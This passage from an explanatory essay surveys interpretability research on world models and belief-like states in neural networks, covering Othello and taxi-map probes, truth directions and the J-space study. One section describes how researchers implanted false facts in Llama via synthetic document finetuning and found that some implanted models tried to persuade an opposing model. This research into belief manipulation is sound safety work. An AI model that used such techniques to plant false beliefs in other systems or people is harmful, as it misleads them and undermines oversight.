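Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and their sun over time. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

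The researchers then trained the network a little further on small sets of new examples. They reasoned that the way a learner fills the gaps between a few examples, called its *inductive bias*, shows what structure it relies on. In 100 of these sets, the right answer depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network relied on these quantities, it should have given similar answers for systems where they were similar. Instead, the network often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

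They also trained it to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

$F = G\dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19$m_1$)), and three left out distance altogether. A learner that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave the correct law every time.

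This is good evidence that the network couldn't easily apply Newton's law to a new task, but the test was partly unfair. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. A network given only positions therefore has little evidence about a planet's mass, and without the mass it can't calculate the force. This doesn't explain why some formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

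The network also had little reason to acquire a force law. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each followed a regular path that ellipses like Kepler's would have been enough to predict. A network that had learned ellipses would have a structural model of how planets move but not of why. The theorem about changing causes gives no reason to expect a model of causes here, because the network never had to predict what would happen if something disturbed a planet.

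What a network learns also depends on how its designers build and train it. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lemos and colleagues, who trained a different type of network on orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, and recovered his law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a direct reply to the orbit experiment, describes the reason for the failure as unclear and proposes that inductive biases guide which world model a transformer learns. If that is right, the failure may be due more to how this network was trained than to transformers in general. The taxi results also suggest that training matters, since networks trained on random walks navigated far more robustly than those trained on shortest paths, though they also had far more training data.

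In other cases, training on prediction alone does seem to produce a structure that the network uses. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. Probes could read from the activations, almost perfectly, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each agent's hidden state. When the researchers swapped in one agent's activations from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those expected after the swap. The intervention worked less well for some other processes. It matters here because Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as the work of two such agents, so the fact that this description fits is not evidence of what is inside the network.

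### What competence is evidence for

If an agent keeps succeeding while certain conditions change, it must carry the information about those conditions that success requires, at least as precisely as its success rate implies. This counts against the idea that reacting to the world is always enough. But it leaves open how the agent stores the information, and it covers only the changes that the agent can cope with. For example, seeing a network give thousands of good routes is not enough reason to expect it to handle a closed road.

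How a system learns may be better evidence of its structure than how it performs. Suppose one car contains the planner with codes for four towns, and can correct its codes. Another contains a table with the right distance for every pair of towns. The two cars drive identically. Then the depot in C moves from kilometre 30 to kilometre 15, and each car drives from B to C and measures 5 kilometres instead of 20. The planner lowers its code for C from 0.3 to 0.15, which also corrects its distances to C from A and D without the car driving those routes. In the other car, only the table's entry for B to C is corrected, so the distances to C from A and D are still wrong.

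Someone watching from outside could tell these cars apart after a few more trips. She could reasonably infer that something in the first car connects the distances to one another, but she would have to open the car to find out whether that was a row of codes or a table with a program that updates all the entries together.

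## Structural models found inside trained networks

To look for a model inside a network, an investigator needs to know what would count as one. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg propose a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A network turns a camera's picture of the living room into commands for the motors. Between the picture and the commands, the network may contain a simplified representation of the room, such as a floor plan with the robot's position on it.

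Let $w$ be the state of the room, $\alpha(w)$ the picture the camera takes, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the picture into activations. Let $g$ be a probe that reads the robot's position from the activations, and $\varphi$ the rule by which someone with a tape measure would get the position directly from the room. The network contains this model if

$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$

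So if the robot is two metres from the door, reading the activations and measuring the floor give the same answer. In real networks the match only has to be approximate. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must also be simple, to rule out trivial matches. For example, $g$ might be a linear probe and $\varphi$ something a person could easily describe.

Some trivial cases still fit the definition, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. A swinging pendulum's state, for example, is its angle and speed, and a few successive readings of the angle are enough to determine both, so a network that receives those readings may not have learned a model of the pendulum. Counts of which words occur near each other also contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore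 think it would take more work to show that language models have learned the maps of places and dates that probes find in them.

A model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output, so information about mood isn't emergent in a network trained to report the mood of a text. A model is *causal* only if it affects what the network does. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed this unit at one value and positive reviews when they fixed it at another. The unit is only a partial model, because a reviewer's mood doesn't determine the next character.

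This definition is weaker than that of a structural model because it covers only the current state of the world and doesn't require the network to work out the results of actions. The mood unit therefore counts as a world model, even though it is a single number and nothing in the experiment shows that the network compares one of its values with another. It could be more like the strip in a thermostat.

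### Othello

The best-known search for a model inside a network used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board.

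The network learned to name legal moves with high accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats a story by Li that explains why accuracy alone didn't settle whether the network was modelling the board or imitating patterns. In the story, a crow outside a window hears two people call out their moves in a board game and eventually starts to call out legal moves itself. The players assume it is imitating patterns of sound until they find seeds on its perch laid out like the discs in their current game. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

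The researchers did the equivalent with the network. They used probes to read the contents of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations to encode a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. The encoded board seems to meet the conditions above. It is hard to read from the list of moves, because a disc can change colour many times after it is played, and the list of legal next moves leaves much of the board undetermined.

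The original probes were nonlinear, so it was unclear how much of the board state they were computing themselves rather than reading from the network. Later researchers found that a linear probe was enough if it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this code is more natural because a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are their opponent's to work out which moves are legal.

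Suppose a network has one activation that is 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another that is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe for colour would fail on these activations because the disc's colour is given by their product, which is not a linear function of them.

| Disc on the square | First activation | Second activation |
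|---|---|---|
| Black, black to move | 1 | 1 |
| Black, white to move | −1 | −1 |
| White, black to move | −1 | 1 |
| White, white to move | 1 | −1 |

The two black cases are at opposite corners of a square, and the two white cases are at the other two. No straight line separates black from white, but multiplying the two activations always gives the colour. So when a linear probe fails, the network may still have a simple code for a slightly different property.

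*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers could also use the new code to intervene on the network. When they pushed the activations for an empty square in the "mine" direction, the network treated the square as occupied by the current player. But the result depended on the network's depth. Deeper networks used the encoded board in their middle layers, while shallow networks encoded it without using it causally.

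### One board or many rules

Many small rules could also have produced the encoded board. One such rule might be that if the opponent has just played C4, any disc on C3 is probably the opponent's. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the Othello network relies on brittle heuristics as well as its model, and they cite two studies from 2023 that found such heuristics. Vafa and colleagues, who tested networks on taxi routes, also applied their stricter tests to Othello and concluded that networks could perform well while being far from the true model.

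The interventions still show that later layers use what the rules produce, even if hundreds of rules fill in the board. But this objection weakens the case for a unified model. A chess program uses the same operation to move a knight from any square. A network with separate rules for separate parts of the board could be right in familiar positions but wrong in unusual ones, and its errors might have no single cause.

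*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) suggests that the encoded board is not tied to one set of rules. The researchers trained small transformers on a mixture of Othello-like games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could be used to change the encoded board in another, almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other game. When the rules of two games conflicted, a localised mechanism in the network resolved the conflict, and the researchers could steer it. When two games had the same rules but different names for the moves, their activations matched after a single rotation, so the distances and angles among the activations were the same.

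Even so, it isn't obvious that the encoded board is a structural model. The probes find 64 entries, each "mine", "yours" or "empty", which could equally be a list of 64 judgements. For the whole to work like a board, something in the network must treat C2, C3 and C4 as a line. The probes don't show that these squares' directions in activation space are arranged in a line, but they needn't be, because the weights that combine the entries could treat the squares as a line instead. Editing the encoded board changes the network's moves appropriately, which is good evidence that the weights do this, at least for many positions. So correspondence and causal role are well established for the deeper Othello networks. The interventions are also evidence that the encoded board contributes to the network's success, since a network that picks moves to fit its encoded board will tend to make illegal moves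 when that board is wrong. But the brittle rules show that the board explains only part of this success.

A network may also organise its model around relations that aren't visible on the board. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku solutions. In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box of an 81-cell grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. The network organised its information by row, column and box rather than cell by cell.

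This makes sense because a solver can tell whether 7 can go in a given cell by checking whether 7 is already in that cell's row, column or box. There are 27 such groups, so 243 facts of the form "this group already contains this digit" cover every case, while a code for each digit in each cell would need 729. In the last layer, each of a small set of units detected when only one digit was still possible for a particular cell and reliably promoted that digit. An investigator who looked only for a copy of the grid could have missed the structure the network relied on most.

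### Inside the taxi network

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports an accurate map inside the taxi network from the previous section, in the version trained on random walks. The network had seemed to show the opposite of Othello, because its directions were nearly always legal but the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from them was incoherent. It has a good map but tracks its position less reliably in unfamiliar conditions, which is almost exactly the reverse of the earlier suggestion that it tracked its position well on a bad map.

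The network has 48 layers, each with 1,600 numbers for every step of the route. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in activation space for each intersection by comparing the network's average activations when the taxi was there with its average activations elsewhere. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy on new rides. They then "teleported" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination by changing only its encoded position. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then reached the destination from the new position on at least one ride. Requiring only one success per intersection is a fairly lenient test, but such successes are hard to explain if the network does not use the encoded position.

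The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3 per cent. In a separate test, linear probes correctly identified the next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases at intersections they hadn't been trained on. These figures are good evidence that the network encodes which streets connect which places, though Beckmann and colleagues' phrase "highly faithful" describes its representation of the intersections better than that of the streets.

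This is the same kind of structural match as in the network that remembers eye position. A move that takes the taxi from one intersection to another also takes the activations from the state for the first to the state for the second. Intersections that are close on the ground tend to have similar directions, but those with the same legal moves resemble each other more, so the activations don't look like a street plan.

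Beckmann and colleagues found that the network navigates using a "goal compass" as well as the map. The compass is a circular arrangement of activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, typically to within about 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

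### Why a good map produced bad routes

The network has 4,516 intersections to encode, and most of the variation among their directions fits into 244 dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages about 48 degrees. Storing more items than there are independent directions is called *superposition*, and it causes interference. A signal of strength 1 for one intersection also registers as about 0.67, the cosine of 48 degrees, along a direction at that angle. If the true signal is weak and there is enough noise, the wrong intersection can register more strongly than the right one.

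This is often harmless because neighbouring directions tend to belong to intersections with the same legal moves. The network briefly represents the taxi at the wrong intersection, makes a move that is also legal at the correct one, and recovers using its record of recent positions. If the signal for the correct intersection weakens further, the network may represent the taxi at a less similar one, and the next move may be illegal.

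This usually happened on journeys unlike those in training. Training rides began about 9 moves from their destinations, but the pairs of places Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were typically 32 moves apart. The network still reached the destination for 81 per cent of these pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of rides. The true signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training.

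Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the failures. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal but others interfered. Removing the noise from the position code cut the probability the network gave to illegal moves by 90 per cent. In another quarter, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal, and strengthening the correct one's signal cut that probability by more than half. For comparison, they also made edits of the same size in random directions.

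They also explain why the network failed the test that compared two routes to the same corner. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct corner. The failures came later, during long or awkward continuations. The researchers lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167 by moving the destination further away while keeping the two routes the same, although the network still encoded the correct corner almost every time.

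This is probably the most complete case of a structural model in a trained network. Probes and interventions show that the activations match the intersections and most of the streets. The teleportation shows that later processing depends on the encoded position (causal sensitivity), and the repairs show that the network does better when that position is more accurate (success relevance). These are the two tests of exploitation. The codes also explain the failures, as they did for the planner with four towns. Someone who knows which intersections have similar directions can predict which mistakes will be harmless.

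Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network is unreliable on unfamiliar journeys, but that doesn't show that it lacks a map. Other, smaller navigation experiments also suggest that networks can learn maps. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), for example, reports that transformers trained on artificial mazes acquire models that causally affect their behaviour.

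### Estimates of a hidden state

A taxi is always at a particular corner, and the sequence of moves determines which one. In other tasks, the evidence is never enough to determine what state the world is in, so the best a network can do is track how likely each state is.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a digit every second. In state A it prints 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and in state B it does the reverse. After each digit, it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the digits starts with a probability of 0.5 that the machine is in state A. If the first digit is 0, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.8. The machine may then have switched, so for the next digit the probability is

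$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$

The same two steps, repeated, give the probabilities after two digits.

| Digits so far | Probability that the machine is now in state A |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0 | 0.57 |
| 0, 1 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1 | 0.16 |

The order of the symbols matters here, so counting the zeros isn't enough. With two hidden states, an observer's probabilities correspond to a point on a line between certainty of A and certainty of B. With three, the point lies in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and each new symbol moves it. For some machines, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

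In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the output of such machines. They worked out the fractal in advance and then found it in the activations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* presents the result as a specific prediction that came true. (The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its results.) A confirmed prediction is more impressive than a match found after the fact, because such matches are easy to find.

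But by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the simplest examples may be close to trivial. In the two-state machine, the probability that the next digit is 0 equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of state A. Anyone can therefore calculate a network's estimate of state A's probability from its output, provided the network predicts well. Machines in which two sets of state probabilities give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions later on provide stronger evidence. Shai and colleagues report that transformers distinguish between such sets too.

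Ehrlich and colleagues extended this research to pairs of agents that respond to each other. An observer could treat each pair as one large machine and track every combination of hidden states. If one agent has three hidden states, and the other has three hidden states and two possible actions, there are 18 combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the observer needs 17 numbers. But if the observer's estimates for the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, and the observer needs only two numbers for the first agent and five for the second. With ten separate components of three states each, the count falls from 59,048 numbers to 20.

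The transformers used the more compact arrangement, keeping the estimates for each agent in a separate part of activation space. After 50,000 training steps, a linear function of the activations accounted for at least 99 per cent of the variation in an ideal observer's probabilities. The interventions described in the previous section show that the predictions depend on these estimates. When the researchers mixed an agent's true estimate with one from another sequence, the predictions fell between those for the two estimates, which suggests that the network uses the estimates as quantities rather than memorising a response to each one. However, grouping the agents' behaviour into coarser categories could break this separation.

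The point in activation space at a given moment is an estimate of how things are, like the harbour master's 0.77 for a storm. The arrangement of all the points, together with the way each symbol moves the network from one to another, reflects the rules of the process and belongs to a model. One activation pattern can therefore play both roles, just as a dot marked "we are here" shows where the traveller is only through its place on the map. However, the activations most directly mirror an ideal observer's uncertainty, and they mirror the hidden machine only through that uncertainty. Since different machines can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, the match can't show which of them the network has modelled.

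For the processes where Ehrlich and colleagues' interventions worked, all three kinds of evidence are strong. The activations match the ideal probabilities and affect predictions, and a closer match explains better performance because those probabilities give the best possible predictions. Where the interventions weren't effective, only the match is clear.

### Counting characters

Each of these networks was trained on one narrow task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model. If a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict where each line will end. It receives words and pieces of words rather than individual characters, so it must track how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

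"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" found that a language model encodes the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of activation space. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in a rat's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then rotate the curve to compare the current count with the line width.

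A simplified version shows how a rotation can measure a distance. The counts lie on a circle of radius 1, with 3 degrees for each character, so a line of 80 characters ends at 240 degrees and a count of 70 is at 210 degrees. When an attention head compares two points on this circle, the result is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head rotates the count by 30 degrees before comparing it with the line's end, the result reaches its maximum of 1 when 10 characters are left. At a count of 50, it is only 0.5. Several heads with different rotations could together measure the remaining space quite precisely.

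The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It encodes these two quantities along separate directions, so a flat boundary can divide the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. With 10 characters left, a 6-character word is on one side of the boundary and a 12-character word is on the other.

Intervening on the count changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupted the counting mechanism and so the line breaks. These results support correspondence, causal role and contribution to success. The relations among the codes matter here too, because the rotation works only if the counts are in order along the curve. But the model's target is very simple, since a line of text has a length and an end but no hidden causes to predict.

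### Models that a network cannot use

Earlier research showed that a language model can also form a representation of a new structure from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, the prompt might describe a long walk around a grid whose squares are named with ordinary words, with "apple" next to "bird" and "bird" next to "lamp". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models could then use these representations.

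The researchers tested whether models with publicly available weights could use the new structure, first to predict the next word and then in a task they call adaptive world modelling. The models struggled to use the new meanings in both tests, even when their activations encoded them. The best commercial reasoning models that the researchers tried were also unreliable on the second task, though nobody outside the companies could examine those models' activations.

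Here, as in the shallow Othello networks, the internal representation matches the structure, but the network makes little or no use of it. The reasons may differ. A shallow network may compute the board state so late that too few layers remain to use it. A large language model has many layers, but its training may have given it little practice in using a structure it has just encountered. The taxi network, by contrast, developed its mechanisms for reading the map over millions of rides on the same streets.

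## Judgement-like states found inside trained networks

To process the sentence "Penguins can fly", a language model has to encode it in its activations, and the same is true of "Penguins cannot fly". Finding a sentence's content in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model takes the sentence to be true. This problem hardly arises for the taxi network, which only has one position to track, but a language model processes novels, lies and mistakes as well as accurate reports. If it makes judgements, something inside it must separate what it accepts from what it merely processes.

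Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe what a judgement-like state could be in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A model has an internal representation of truth if it tags sentences as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and uses the tag when working out what to output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief, such as inferring a person's beliefs from her bets, don't work on it. A language model can't collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

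A language model might track the truth to help it predict text, just as it might use accurate geography. This is a reply to some sceptics, who say that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein make a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, whether or not they knew the truth about anything, yet people track the truth on many subjects.

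### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks mostly true things as true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true and "Paris is the capital of France" as false |
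| Coherence | The marks fit together logically, and sentences with the same meaning get the same mark | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | An investigator can read the state in the same way whatever the subject | It separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities |
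| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | An investigator shifts "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model still recommends an umbrella |

Accuracy is a requirement even though beliefs can be false, because someone learning to interpret an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. True beliefs are also supposed to explain why the model performs well. But investigators can only test accuracy on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe could score well by detecting statements that are easy to verify online, or that most people in Western countries believe.

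An investigator can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is also a weak standard, though, because a state could mark as true whatever holds in an imaginary world with a different law of gravity, and its marks would be perfectly coherent.

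Uniformity is a different kind of requirement, which Herrmann and Levinstein call pragmatic. An investigator needs it to read a model's beliefs on subjects where she doesn't already know the truth. A model might have one tag for geography and another for arithmetic, and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would in some sense have beliefs. So a lack of uniformity is a problem for the investigator, but only weak evidence that the model makes no judgements.

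Whether a model uses a representation comes closest to distinguishing a judgement from an idle record, but this standard is the hardest to test. If an investigator changes a noun from plural to singular, she knows which verb form the model should produce. If she changes what the model takes to be true, the effect she should expect depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive someone would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would differ from an honest model's.

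### The search for a truth direction

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched networks' activations, without labelling any statements as true or false, for a pattern that was logically consistent, so that, for instance, a statement and its negation wouldn't both count as true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the activations for statements they had labelled true or false, and the probes reached high accuracy.

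In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the accuracy of these probes on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "not" and was right about 80 per cent of plain sentences would be right about only 20 per cent of their negations, so it would score 50 per cent on an equal mix, about as badly as these probes did. The method of Burns and colleagues also failed when negation changed the phrasing.

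Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of several types of statement without a single feature for truth.

But a probe can fail on negated sentences even when the model has a single code for truth. Suppose a layer with two units encodes statements as follows.

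| Statement | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain and false | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Negated and true | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negated and false | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on plain statements might learn to add the two activations. It would always be right about plain statements, but it would learn nothing about negated ones. A probe that read only the first unit would be right every time. Training only on plain statements can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, however, because Azaria and Mitchell's probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences.

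More recent evidence suggests that probes can at least carry over from one topic to another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained linear probes on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that the probes also worked well on simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. With a smaller model, they trained probes on 59 subjects at a time and tested them on a sixtieth subject, where the probes were highly accurate on genuine facts. This is good evidence of uniformity across topics for simple statements. Uniformity across logical forms may be harder to find. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences combined more clauses, perhaps because a model has to evaluate "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" before it can evaluate the two together.

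### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

These probes test for facts that a model learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues tried to make a model, Llama 3.3 70B, believe 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, and measured how far the change went. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned slightly earlier events or were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

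The simplest method was prompting. The researchers had another language model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and kept the best one. A second method, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights so that a given subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for the best temperature for baking cakes. For the third method, synthetic document finetuning, the researchers described in detail a world in which the false fact was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

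To test *generality*, they gave the model tasks that the false fact should affect indirectly. If the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that temperature in a program for a smart oven and estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery. Prompting and synthetic documents usually produced such effects, though less successfully for the least plausible facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

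If one change spreads to many answers, the model may be storing the fact in something like a map, as the car did when it corrected three distances by changing one code. But the descriptions of the imaginary worlds already included some of each fact's implications, so Llama may have learned many of the implications separately when it was trained on the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. That fits both explanations, because varied documents could help a model connect a fact with other facts it has learned, or could cover more of the implications.

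The *robustness* tests separated the methods more clearly. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often abandoned it. Most of those trained on synthetic documents kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. When the researchers implanted six facts in a reasoning model, letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken them.

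One control experiment helps distinguish judging from supposing. The researchers took a model without the document training and told it to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on ordinary questions, but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on the documents didn't show this drop, so they were probably not just pretending.

The least plausible facts were much less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, its response correctly described the law as false. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, it is hard to say that this model had either belief about gravity.

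How plausible a fact was to the original model helped to predict whether the training would succeed, though one measure of plausibility worked better than the other. The probabilities that the original model gave to the true and false answers explained about 60 per cent of the variation on most tests. Its ratings of each fact's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. So a model's statements about a claim can be a worse guide to how it treats the claim than the probabilities behind its answers.

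*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents while the relevant facts were in its prompt, so that it would learn to believe whatever facts appeared there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs didn't withstand several turns of push-back as well as beliefs the researchers had trained directly into the weights.

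### Truth probes on implanted facts

Finally, Slocum and colleagues measured whether an implanted fact resembled genuine knowledge inside the network. In Chalmers's terms, they trained the network on documents to try to change a long-standing belief in the weights, and used probes to look for the resulting judgement in the activations.

Ordinary truth probes usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. They did so whether the false fact was introduced through prompting or synthetic documents, although the prompted models abandoned it much more easily. A truth probe therefore doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a claim. It could be detecting a weak judgement or what the model is about to say.

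In a stricter follow-up test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and trained probes specifically to tell the false facts from true ones, including facts the model already knew. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. So at least for plausible facts, the probes found no single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

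Even where a probe could tell them apart, the model might still have believed both. One such probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations and on others that respond to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected the style of the text the model learned a fact from, rather than doubt about the fact.

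### States that a model can report

People usually express their judgements in words, so one might instead look for the internal states that a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, examines these states. Anthropic's introduction to the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares them to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

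The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

$h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction is the rate at which the last-layer activations change with those at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The last layer determines the model's next word, so the result gives a direction in activation space for each word in the vocabulary. Activations along the direction for "spider" make the model more disposed to say "spider" at some point, though it may never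 do so. Averaging matters because in a single prompt the same activations might lead to the word for a reason specific to that prompt.

At most about 25 of these word directions are strongly active at once. The researchers call the part of activation space that such small combinations can reach the *J-space*. It typically accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split other representations of such concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside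 part.

The J-space also contains reasoning steps that never appear in the text. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same swap could also work for different questions, as when replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

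The state for "spider" looks like a judgement here, because the model uses it as the answer to an unspoken question and draws a further conclusion from it. But a model that merely supposed the animal was a spider could reach the same answer in the same way. Other results show more clearly that a state can be available for report without being judged true. When the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting, "orange" became the most active word, though the model hadn't judged anything about oranges. Even an instruction to ignore a topic made words for that topic more active than they were with no instruction.

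These states also mostly stand for single words, so, like the units of a sparse autoencoder, they don't show how concepts combine into propositions, which a thought log would have to show.

Conversely, a model can use information that isn't available for report. For example, Claude uses a character count to decide where to break lines. While it continued a text with fixed-width lines, no number words were active in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words became active, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, after the model had read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

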